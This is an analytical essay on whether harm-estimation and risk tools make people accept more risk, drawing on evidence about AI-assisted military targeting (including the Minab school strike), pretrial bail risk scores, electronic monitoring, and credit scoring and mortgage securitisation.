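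Bloomberg later reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account. Despite the headline, investigators listed overreliance on AI as only one contributing factor, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that looks for such problems.

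CNN's sources instead said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets carried repeated warnings to check the old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

In each account, nobody corrected old intelligence. As with other misidentified targets, a better estimate of civilian harm would probably not have saved the school, so Minab is weak evidence that harm estimates lead to more strikes. It is relevant, though, to the danger of trusting a safeguard too much. If Bloomberg's account is right, some staff relied on a check that Maven did not perform. If CNN's is right, a check existed but failed because of the pressure to move quickly.

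### Fewer people to check the targets

The Pentagon had also removed most of the people whose job was to notice this kind of mistake. Its civilian harm teams helped commanders with planning and made sure targets were military sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The equivalent team at Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, went from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no civilian harm specialist had reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

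Meanwhile, the centre was developing an AI assistant to help military staff analyse where civilians were. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%. Staff could use the time saved to study each target more closely or to clear many more targets. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool built on Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". But the exercise measured speed, and an assessment that relies on an old map will contain the map's errors however quickly it is produced.

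Several officials say the Pentagon cut the staff out of hostility to the whole effort, and one told The Intercept that the leadership would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. The reporting doesn't establish that the cuts were made because the Pentagon trusted the AI, which would be risk compensation on a large scale. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

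The cuts also make it harder to judge the tools. The Pentagon abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm. In May 2026, Cooper said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Without a count of civilian deaths, a military can't calculate harm per strike or tell whether a tool has reduced it.

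### Stricter rules and the cost of not striking

US drone strikes in Pakistan provide a counterexample. Paul Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps found that civilian casualties fell there under the Obama administration's rule that a strike could go ahead only with near certainty that it would not harm civilians. The rule still depended on someone estimating the harm in advance. Such an estimate can restrain strikes when the threshold is close to zero, even though it can license them when the threshold is 20.

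The study has a timing problem like the one in Somalia. Strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010 and were already falling before President Obama announced the rule in 2013, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. But it is hard to argue that requiring an estimate made commanders there more willing to strike.

Charles Dunlap, the Air Force lawyer who thought Bugsplat would make commanders more accountable, has since argued, like General Deptula, that such rules can lead to civilian deaths. In an essay on the war against Islamic State, he applied the usual term, "moral hazard," to inaction instead. A fair count of total harm has to include civilians killed by fighters whom the US declined to bomb, though estimates of collateral damage omit them.

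This argument is hard to apply to a single low-ranking fighter at home. If the only benefit were civilian lives saved, a strike expected to kill 20 civilians would make sense only if he would otherwise have caused more than 20 civilian deaths. Military advantage can include other things, such as shortening a battle, but anyone relying on those benefits should have to specify them. Dunlap's point is a good reason to estimate the harm from refusing a strike, but it doesn't justify assuming that the harm is always large.

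### What these cases can show about cause

None of the three campaigns shows commanders approving more strikes because a tool had lowered the estimated harm. Gaza comes closest, since officers used low estimates to satisfy a numerical limit, but the military had raised that limit at the same time. In Somalia and Iran, the tool reportedly served mainly to find targets and speed up planning. Somalia's record since 2017 suggests that political decisions affect the number of strikes more than the technology does.

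The technology can still contribute to harm, because a tool and a looser approval rule can multiply each other's effects. Suppose a staff can prepare 10 proposals a week and a strict commander approves 30% of them, which gives three strikes. A looser rule that approves 80% gives eight. A tool that lets the staff prepare 100 similar proposals gives 30 strikes under the strict rule and 80 under the looser one. The rule alone adds five strikes and the tool alone adds 27, but together they add 77. Neither change alone accounts for most of that increase, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

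Better records could show whether harm estimates have led to more strikes. Researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, when each unit received it, and which proposals commanders refused. They could then compare units that worked under the same rules but got the tool at different times, as Cohen and Einav did with states that adopted seat belt laws at different times. Some of this information, such as the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted, is presumably in classified files.

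## Risk scores in bail decisions

A judge deciding on bail risks harming someone either way, unlike a commander, who can avoid directly harming anyone near a target by refusing a strike. Keeping a defendant in jail until trial harms the defendant, and releasing the defendant may harm someone else. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that pretrial detention affects later outcomes such as the likelihood of conviction, and that people awaiting trial make up two thirds of US jail inmates.

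A low risk score can make it easier for a judge to release someone they would otherwise have jailed, and a high score can make it easier to jail someone they would otherwise have released. Any measure of total harm has to include the harm from both decisions. If a county reports only that released defendants are committing fewer crimes, readers can't tell whether it achieved this by jailing more people.

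The two kinds of mistake also differ in how visible they are. A crime committed by a released defendant may be on the evening news, but nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, this difference may push decision-makers to be too harsh.

### From a criminal record to a score

The best-known bail risk tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, be arrested again, and be arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. The designers derived the factors' weights from 750,000 observations.

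Anyone can work out the scores by hand from the point tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by the same organisation. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year.

| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
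| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The pending charge matters most for the new-arrest score. It adds three points, even though no court has yet found him guilty of it, while an earlier felony conviction would add only one. Without the pending charge, his new-arrest score would be 3 instead of 5.

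Each area that uses the PSA has to write its own policy, a grid that matches these scores to levels of release and supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says that a group including policymakers and community members should help write the grid, that the grid should never include detention, and that judges always make the final decision. *PSA Requirements* (2022) also rules out money bail in the grid and says courts should express scores as a likelihood of success rather than failure. The tool's developers therefore supply the harm estimate and local officials set the approval threshold, so two counties could give the same shoplifter the same scores and treat him very differently.

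### What better predictions could achieve

The strongest case for these tools comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018). The study trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of thousands of New York City bail cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. The main analysis defined "crime" as failing to appear in court. By that definition, the model could have cut the number of people in jail by about 42% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by about 25% without jailing any more people.

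Courts could use an improvement in prediction entirely to release more people. Each release would then be safer, but the total harm to the public would stay the same. They could instead use it entirely to reduce that harm, which would leave the jail as full as before. Albright points out that ranking defendants by risk can't settle which use is better, because the ranking doesn't determine how many people to jail.

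The simulation also lacked data on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers handled this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who saw similar cases. The simulation's biggest assumption was that the model would make the decision. In practice a judge does, and the results have been much less impressive.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release more people

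Kentucky's checklist, which predated the PSA, gave defendants between 0 and 24 points. Judges saw only whether the risk was low (up to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing defendants on those terms in only 32%. The legislature did not change how the score worked, but it set the cut-off for recommending release at below 14 points, when a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have been below 4.

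Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from about 31%. High-risk cases, which got no recommendation, showed no similar rise. Some judges may have ignored the scores until the law required judges to consider them, so Albright estimated how often this happened and adjusted for it. Near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone still increased lenient bail by 30% to 40%.

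Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk.

Albright explains the change with a model in which judges care about blame. Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit misconduct, B the blame the judge would then get for having been lenient, and D what the judge expects to lose by setting money bail. The judge is lenient if p × B is less than D, or equivalently if p is less than D/B. If D is 1 and B is 5, the judge will accept up to a 20% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation shifts half the blame to the legislature, B falls to 2.5 and the judge will accept up to 40%, though the defendant is no safer than before.

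This is moral hazard, and it resembles the military cut-off, which let a commander answer a doubtful lawyer by pointing to a number. The Kentucky data rule out the simplest alternative, that the recommendation affected decisions only by informing judges about risk, but they don't prove that concern about blame was the reason. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to explain why, and some may have found it easier to go along, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Others may have thought they should respect the law. The data also cover less than three months before the change.

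Albright cites similar evidence from US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

### Why so few more people left jail

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied over a million Kentucky cases and found that the state's risk-assessment law led judges to set more lenient bail but only slightly increased releases. The increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that following the recommendations would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points.

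The two sets of findings are compatible because Albright measured the terms of bail and Stevenson measured whether defendants were released. Some defendants can afford money bail, so dropping the requirement saves them money without changing whether they are released.

Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial rose with the extra releases. Kentucky therefore got slightly more of both the benefit and the harm of release, whereas in the simulation jailing fell without a rise in crime. These increases don't by themselves show that the extra releases were a mistake, because jailing those defendants would also have done harm.

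According to Albright, judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The difference appeared among moderate-risk defendants in a 2019 Kentucky study that The Intercept described. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more, and part because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. Judges can therefore apply the same risk threshold more strictly to one group than to another.

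Blame can also push judges towards detention. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list places that had largely ended cash bail, and told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. That October, North Carolina abolished release on a written promise to appear, after a man whom a magistrate had released on such a promise was charged with killing a passenger on a Charlotte train. In Albright's model, such pressure raises B and makes judges less willing to release people at any given score.

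In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) finds that scores may also lend legitimacy to judges' decisions. If so, a judge can use a high score to defend a detention as easily as a low one to defend a release.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores statewide in the early 2000s for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, to keep the lowest-risk quarter of them out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentencing before and after the change.

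In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

Judges had aims that the score ignored. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges tend to be lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. This leniency counts as an error when measured against the score, though a judge may see it as the right sentence for a 19-year-old. Simulations that treat every departure from predicted risk as a mistake will therefore exaggerate how much a tool can improve on judges.

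### A randomized trial in Dane County

Researchers who compare decisions before and after a new law can mistake the effects of other changes for those of the score. A study in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by giving judges the PSA in some cases and withholding it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) analyzed about 1,900 first court appearances from the study. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, which made the choice effectively random.

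Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. There were hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. A small overall effect is still possible, because a trial of this size could easily miss a change of four percentage points, the whole increase in releases in Kentucky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same trial to examine whether seeing the PSA made judges more accurate. Judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying a deposit. A decision counted as correct if the judge set cash bail for someone who would otherwise have committed misconduct, or a signature bond for someone who would not. Seeing the PSA didn't improve accuracy, and following its recommendations automatically would generally have done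 worse than the judges did.

The New York simulation used a very different tool, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. The PSA is a nine-item checklist, and Dane County judges also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from a defence lawyer about the defendant's home, job and family. A richer model might have helped them more, or it might have made no difference if they gave it as little weight as they seem to have given the PSA.

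The trial has another weakness because the same judge decides cases with and without the score, so seeing some scores could affect the other decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this problem with simulated judges. Data from a newer trial in four Utah counties solve a different problem, because judges there worked from paper files in an online system and researchers could see everything the judges saw. *Triage Score* (2026) uses these data to develop a new kind of risk score that accounts for how the judge's decision affects the outcome.

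### Whether seeing a score changes how people weigh risk

If judges release more people after seeing a score, they may have learned that the defendants are safer than they thought, or they may have become more willing to accept risk. Only the second is a change in the approval threshold. Court records can't distinguish the two because they don't show how risky the judge thought each defendant was.

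Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate them. They recruited 2,140 members of the US public online. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Half of each group saw a risk score, given as a percentage without a recommendation.

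Within each of these groups, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk and the others made the decisions. No one did both, because estimating the risk could itself make people pay more attention to it. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as a measure of how risky the decision-makers thought that person was. This let them compare decisions about defendants who seemed equally risky, with and without a score.

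In the bail experiment, the score slightly lowered the average perceived risk, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The score also made decisions depend more heavily on risk. Participants became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain someone with a perceived risk of 30%, but 8.7 points more likely to detain someone at 60%. A court that looked only at the overall detention rate would have seen a modest improvement and missed the increased detention of people seen as higher risk.

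Black defendants gained less from the change. In Green and Chen's simulation of the new weighting alone, detention fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

In the loans experiment, participants became stricter. The score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have dropped from 22.1% to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, but the rejection rate barely changed, ending at 23.1%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. This is the reverse of risk compensation, since participants became less tolerant of risk when the tool made applicants look safer.

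Participants didn't seem to notice that seeing a score had changed how they made decisions. Those who saw one expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though their own decisions depended more on risk. Asking approvers whether a tool has changed their standards is therefore unlikely to be a good way to find out.

A weakness of the experiment is that the decision-makers never said how risky they thought anyone was. People who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a good reason to move close to the score that the decision-makers didn't have. If the decision-makers trusted the score less, they would have believed the applicants were riskier than the averages suggest, and they would look stricter than they were. In the bail experiment, a score could also make different people's impressions more alike, which by itself would make their decisions track the average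 more closely. Green and Chen argue that their data rule out some other explanations, such as greater confidence in the estimates.

The participants were also not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their choices. Green and Chen describe another experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Risk scores can change decisions in ways their designers didn't intend, but neither experiment shows that they generally make people more willing to accept risk.

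### Electronic monitoring and wider control

An ankle monitor affects a bail decision in the same way that a smaller bomb affects a decision to strike. It makes release safer, so a judge may release someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail. But the judge can also put a monitor on someone who would have been released without one. Criminologists use the term *net-widening* for extending a milder form of control to people who would not have faced the harsher one.

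Whether monitoring reduces the harm to defendants depends on how many of them it keeps out of jail. Suppose a period of monitoring does a fraction c of the harm of the jail stay it would replace, and a share x of the people who wear monitors would otherwise have been in jail. Each of those people is spared 1 − c, and each of the others suffers an extra c. Monitoring reduces total harm to defendants if:

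x × (1 − c) > (1 − x) × c

Electronic monitoring helps defendants overall if x > c, where x is the share of monitored defendants who would otherwise have been in jail and c is the harm of monitoring as a fraction of the harm of jail. If monitoring is a fifth as harmful as jail, more than a fifth of them must otherwise have been in jail. The break-even share rises if people wear monitors for much longer than they would have spent in jail, or if missed curfews and flat batteries send them back to jail. The rule doesn't count any crime that monitoring prevents.

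In *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, the economist Roman Rivera compares electronic monitoring with both detention and ordinary release in Cook County, Illinois. He uses the near-random assignment of bail judges, some of whom ordered monitoring more often than others. Compared with detention, monitoring led to more low-level misconduct before trial, but defendants had better case outcomes and their later crimes cost less overall. Compared with ordinary release, it reduced missed court dates but led to more new cases for breaking the conditions of release. Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail but may not prevent enough serious crime to justify using it on people who would otherwise have been released.

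National figures can't show whether most people on electronic monitors would otherwise have been jailed or released without one. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, estimated that the number of people on monitors in the US grew nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2021, while the number in jails and prisons fell by about a sixth. Some people may have been monitored instead of jailed, but incarceration could have fallen for other reasons, and the monitoring total includes immigration cases.

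Risk scores could encourage net-widening if a local grid assigns monitoring to everyone above a certain score, including people whom a judge would have released without it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tries to prevent this by telling courts to use the least restrictive conditions that work and to reserve monitoring for the people least likely to succeed. The main studies of risk scores can't show whether courts follow this advice. Albright counts any release without money bail as lenient, whatever other conditions come with it. Imai and colleagues set aside all conditions except bail to keep their analysis simple, so the results of their Dane County trial would not show whether judges responded to high scores by ordering more ankle monitors.

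## Credit scores and the decision to lend

Unlike a commander or a judge, a lender has a direct financial reason to be careful, because it loses money when a borrower defaults. Credit scores help lenders estimate the risk of that loss. They don't measure what a default does to the borrower, and a lender can protect itself in ways that leave the borrower worse off.

### What a credit score predicts

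FICO, the most widely used US credit score, ranks people by their chance of credit trouble in the next two years. This can range from one missed payment to bankruptcy, as Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) explain in a draft of *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

Payment history makes up 35% of a person's credit score and the amount owed another 30%, according to Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025) in *Fintech Innovations in Banking*. The rest depends on how long the person has had credit, how much of it is new and what kinds they use. Salary, savings and employment history don't count, so someone about to lose a job can have the same score as someone with secure work and money in the bank.

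A borrower who defaults can lose a car or a home, and Jagtiani and colleagues note that a default can make later credit harder to get. These harms don't affect the score's accuracy, and a borrower who goes without heating to keep up the payments counts as a success.

Some steps lenders take to limit their own losses directly increase borrowers' losses. *Collateral Damage* (Garmaise, Jansen and Winegar, 2025) studied car loans after manufacturers discontinued a model, which made those cars weaker security for a loan. Lenders asked for larger down payments and, after a default, recovered more money from borrowers personally.

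### How a higher interest rate can protect only the lender

Suppose a lender is considering a one-year loan of $1,000 to someone with a 30% chance of default, and expects to recover $400 if the borrower defaults. At 10% interest, the lender expects to get back 0.7 × $1,100 + 0.3 × $400 = $890, so it refuses. It then considers charging 40%. The larger payment raises the chance of default to 35%, but the lender now expects to get back 0.65 × $1,400 + 0.35 × $400 = $1,050, so it approves the loan.

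| | 10% interest | 40% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 30% | 35% |
| Lender's expected profit | –$110 | $50 |
| Interest if the borrower repays | $100 | $400 |
| Borrower's expected harm from default, at $2,000 each | $600 | $700 |

A lender with a thousand such loans could count on a profit even though more than a third of its borrowers would default. The borrower is worse off because repaying costs $300 more and default is more likely. The cheaper loan was never on offer, so approving the loan at 40% adds the full $700 of expected harm, just as approving the strike with the smaller bomb added four expected deaths.

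The borrower might still be right to accept the loan, for instance if it pays for a car they need to get to work, but the lender's profit is not evidence that accepting is the right choice.

### Three ways a score can increase lending

A credit score can give a lender better information, so that it finds good borrowers it used to refuse. It can also lead staff to check less, because a good score seems to make other checks unnecessary. And it can help the lender pass the risk on to investors or the public, who rely on the score when they accept that risk.

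Skipping checks is moral hazard in the strict sense only if the lender passes on the risk. A lender that keeps its loans bears its own losses, and skipping checks on them may even be sensible if the checks cost more than they save.

### A car lender that adopted scoring

The best case for scoring comes from a US company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001 it asked every buyer for at least $600 down and didn't look at credit histories. It then began to score applicants. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest and let those with better scores borrow for more expensive cars.

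*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) compares the year 2000 with the 12 months after credit scoring was introduced. The share of applicants who bought a car fell by about 15%. Almost one in four high-risk applicants had bought a car before scoring, which cut that share by more than half. The default rate among high-risk buyers also fell, from 70% to 62%, so defaults per 100 high-risk applicants fell from about 17 to about 7.

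Low-risk applicants were about as likely to buy as before, but they took larger loans for better cars. Their default rate didn't change much. The company's profit rose by more than $1,000 per loan for both groups, on loans that averaged about $9,000.

Better information made this lender stricter with its riskiest customers, the opposite of what critics of such tools fear. It had been losing money on many of those loans, so it had good reason to stop. The larger loans to low-risk buyers are more like the commander's choice of a bigger bomb. Adams, Einav and Levin found in related work on subprime car loans that default rates rise significantly with loan size, so lending more to a low-risk buyer offsets some of the reduction in risk.

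Borrowers paid for part of the extra profit. Low-risk buyers chose cars that cost the company $431 more than before, but the company charged these buyers $1,125 more. Interest rates averaged close to 30% throughout, and fewer than 40% of all loans were fully repaid. Scoring made this business safer for the lender, but most of its high-risk customers still defaulted.

Other events could explain some of these changes. The economy weakened in 2001, but that should have increased defaults. Einav and colleagues also saw the same pattern at essentially every dealership.

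A later experiment avoids the problem. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to human staff or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans had a 6.8% lower default rate and earned 10.2% more profit. An earlier version of the paper (2020) reports 140,000 applications and higher interest rates on the algorithm's loans.

### Less checking above a score of 620

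Mortgage lenders often sell their loans in large pools to investors, a practice called securitisation. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to look for problems that investors can't see, such as a borrower's insecure job.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested this using a credit score cutoff in the US subprime market. Investors preferred loans to borrowers with a score of at least 620, though a borrower with 621 is hardly different from one with 619. A 2008 draft of the paper used more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, investors held more than twice as many from just above 620 as from just below it.

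Loans just above the cut-off were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years than loans just below it, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, against an average default rate of 5%. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked the borrowers above the cut-off less carefully. Loans with full documentation had a different cut-off, at 600, and showed no significant jump in defaults there. That fits the explanation, because full paperwork leaves less for a loan officer to find out.

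Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above a credit score of 620 but dispute the reason. They argue that lenders were following instructions from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that dominate the purchase of US mortgages. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one from 620 to 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Both companies built these cut-offs into approval software, which lenders also used for loans they kept rather than sold.

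If instructions explain the jump in defaults, the jump should appear even where lenders were no more likely to sell the loan. The original study used only loans that lenders had sold, so it couldn't test this. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept. Among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a score of 620, from about 23%, while the share of loans sold did not rise. Among larger loans, the default rate jumped by 3.4 points and the share sold by only 2.

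A lender might check applicants less closely above a cut-off score even if it keeps every loan, as a small calculation based on their model shows. Suppose a closer check costs $1 for every $100 lent and catches half of the people who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. The check pays for itself only if more than 2% of applicants would default. When the expected default rate is just over 2%, the lender checks, and the rate among borrowers falls to about 1%. The lender doesn't check applicants just under 2%, so their rate stays near 2%. Even without moral hazard, then, borrowers with slightly better scores default about twice as often.

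The original team replied that the critics had hidden the effect by mixing two markets, loans for private investors and loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Using data on both sold and kept loans, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, found that securitisation affected checking for low-documentation subprime loans through both how quickly and how often lenders could sell. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also argued that studying only low-documentation loans biases the test, because asking for less paperwork is itself a way of checking less.

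*Screen More, Sell Later* (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2025) measures lenders' checking more directly, by counting the days between a borrower's application and the closing of the loan, which averaged 29. Low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 closed sooner than those just below it, by 1.2 to 2.4 days for Alt-A loans, a class between prime and subprime, and by up to half a day for subprime loans. Their default rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher. This is strong evidence that lenders checked less above the cut-off, but the cut-off affected both lenders' instructions and how easily they could sell the loans, so the timing alone can't show which led them to check less.

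Evidence from outside the 620 dispute supports the moral hazard explanation. At the end of 2007, mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy became much harder to sell, while smaller ones could still be sold readily. *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?* (Choi and Kim, 2020) found that lenders then spent significantly longer on applications for the larger loans than on the smaller ones. The gap widened more at banks that had relied heavily on selling their loans. Large loans may also have become riskier in the housing slump, but that wouldn't easily explain the difference between banks.

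Loan sales therefore probably did weaken lenders' checks on borrowers. The jump at a credit score of 620 is poor evidence of how much, because a lender following instructions on loans it meant to keep would have produced a similar jump.

### Models that fail once people act on them

A model that predicts loan defaults learns from loans that somebody has already screened, and it can fail if the screening stops. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 10 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them all and rejects only six, all of whom would have defaulted. The lender makes 94 loans, four borrowers default, and a model trained on the results predicts a default rate of about 4% for that score.

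Investors now buy any loan with that score at a price based on the 4% figure. The lender has no reason to pay for interviews, so it stops them and approves all 100 applicants, and ten default. The applicants are no riskier than before and the model hasn't changed, but its estimate is now less than half the true rate.

In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found that models for predicting default became less accurate for subprime mortgages between 1997 and 2006. In a 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of their loans than they did later, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few, and the error grew as lenders securitised more loans. The errors were largest for people with low credit scores who borrowed most of the value of the house, the cases where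 a loan officer's own enquiries would have been most useful.

Lenders also came to rely more on the numbers that investors could see when setting interest rates. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

Falling house prices explain some of the error, but the model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted it on more recent loans and added the later change in house prices, about half the error remained. They also fitted a model to some of the early loans, and its average error was close to zero when it predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before the boom in loan sales.

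Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. It seriously complicates testing a harm-reduction tool on old records. The tool may look accurate because people did their own checks when those records were created, and it may stop being accurate once they trust it enough to stop checking.

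### German banks that estimated their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. From 2007, German banks could choose to have this capital requirement depend on their own models of default risk. A lower risk estimate reduced the requirement and let the bank lend more, so the bank gained when its own estimate of harm was low.

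In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) used banks' staged move to model-based rules to study their effects. The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and loans made under the model-based rules had higher default and loss rates. Behn and colleagues also report that the large banks that used models got lower capital requirements and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not use them. Total lending may therefore have risen much less.

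The published version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), found that banks understated risk more where they gained more from doing so. The financial crisis began soon after the reform, and any model fitted to calmer years would have failed to predict some defaults, but innocent mistakes would be unlikely to follow banks' interests so closely. Of the three failures, this is the clearest case of moral hazard, because understating risk left less shareholders' money to protect everyone else from losses.

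### Machine-learning underwriting

Recent models use more data than a credit score does, including the money going into and out of an applicant's bank account. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), a study by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, found that machine learning and bank-account data widened access to credit without increasing lenders' default risk. The model that combined account data with credit records had the highest approval rates at most levels of risk. However, FinRegLab tested the models on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, so the study couldn't show how lenders would behave once they relied on the models.

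Some evidence comes from actual lending. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Jagtiani and colleagues examined large US banks before and after they partnered with financial technology firms. The banks gave higher credit card limits to people with low or missing scores. Defaults fell among customers with missing scores. The banks' mortgage default rates also fell, though the banks didn't make larger mortgage loans to riskier borrowers. Some of these borrowers got cheaper mortgages because the bank could now tell that they were good risks.

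Small firms may also benefit. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) compares different lenders' decisions on the same applicant. Younger business owners were more likely to get a loan from a lender that looked at recent cash flow. These owners have had less time to build a credit record, so better information seems to have widened their access to credit.

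Lenders' own figures are harder to interpret. According to PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations*, the head of OppFi, a US online lender, reported that 79% of approvals in the fourth quarter of 2025 were automatic, meaning they needed no human involvement, and said this had helped increase lending by 48% in a year. Lending could have grown because the model identified more good borrowers, because staff time no longer limited the number of loans, or because the company accepted more risk.

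Automation can also fail when conditions change, even if lenders haven't passed the risk on to anyone else. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2026) compared automated and human lending decisions before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, using data on millions of US car loans. Default rates on automated loans rose relative to loans that people had reviewed, mostly among high-risk borrowers. Lenders that used only automation also fared worse than those that kept some human review, and they passed part of the cost on to customers through higher prices.

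Jagtiani and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the newer tools kept their advantage during the pandemic. This is compatible with Khoei's result, because the earlier study compared the tools with traditional measures of risk, while Khoei compared automated decisions with human ones. In a crisis, a model can do better than a credit score and still do worse than a person who knows that the borrower's employer has just closed.

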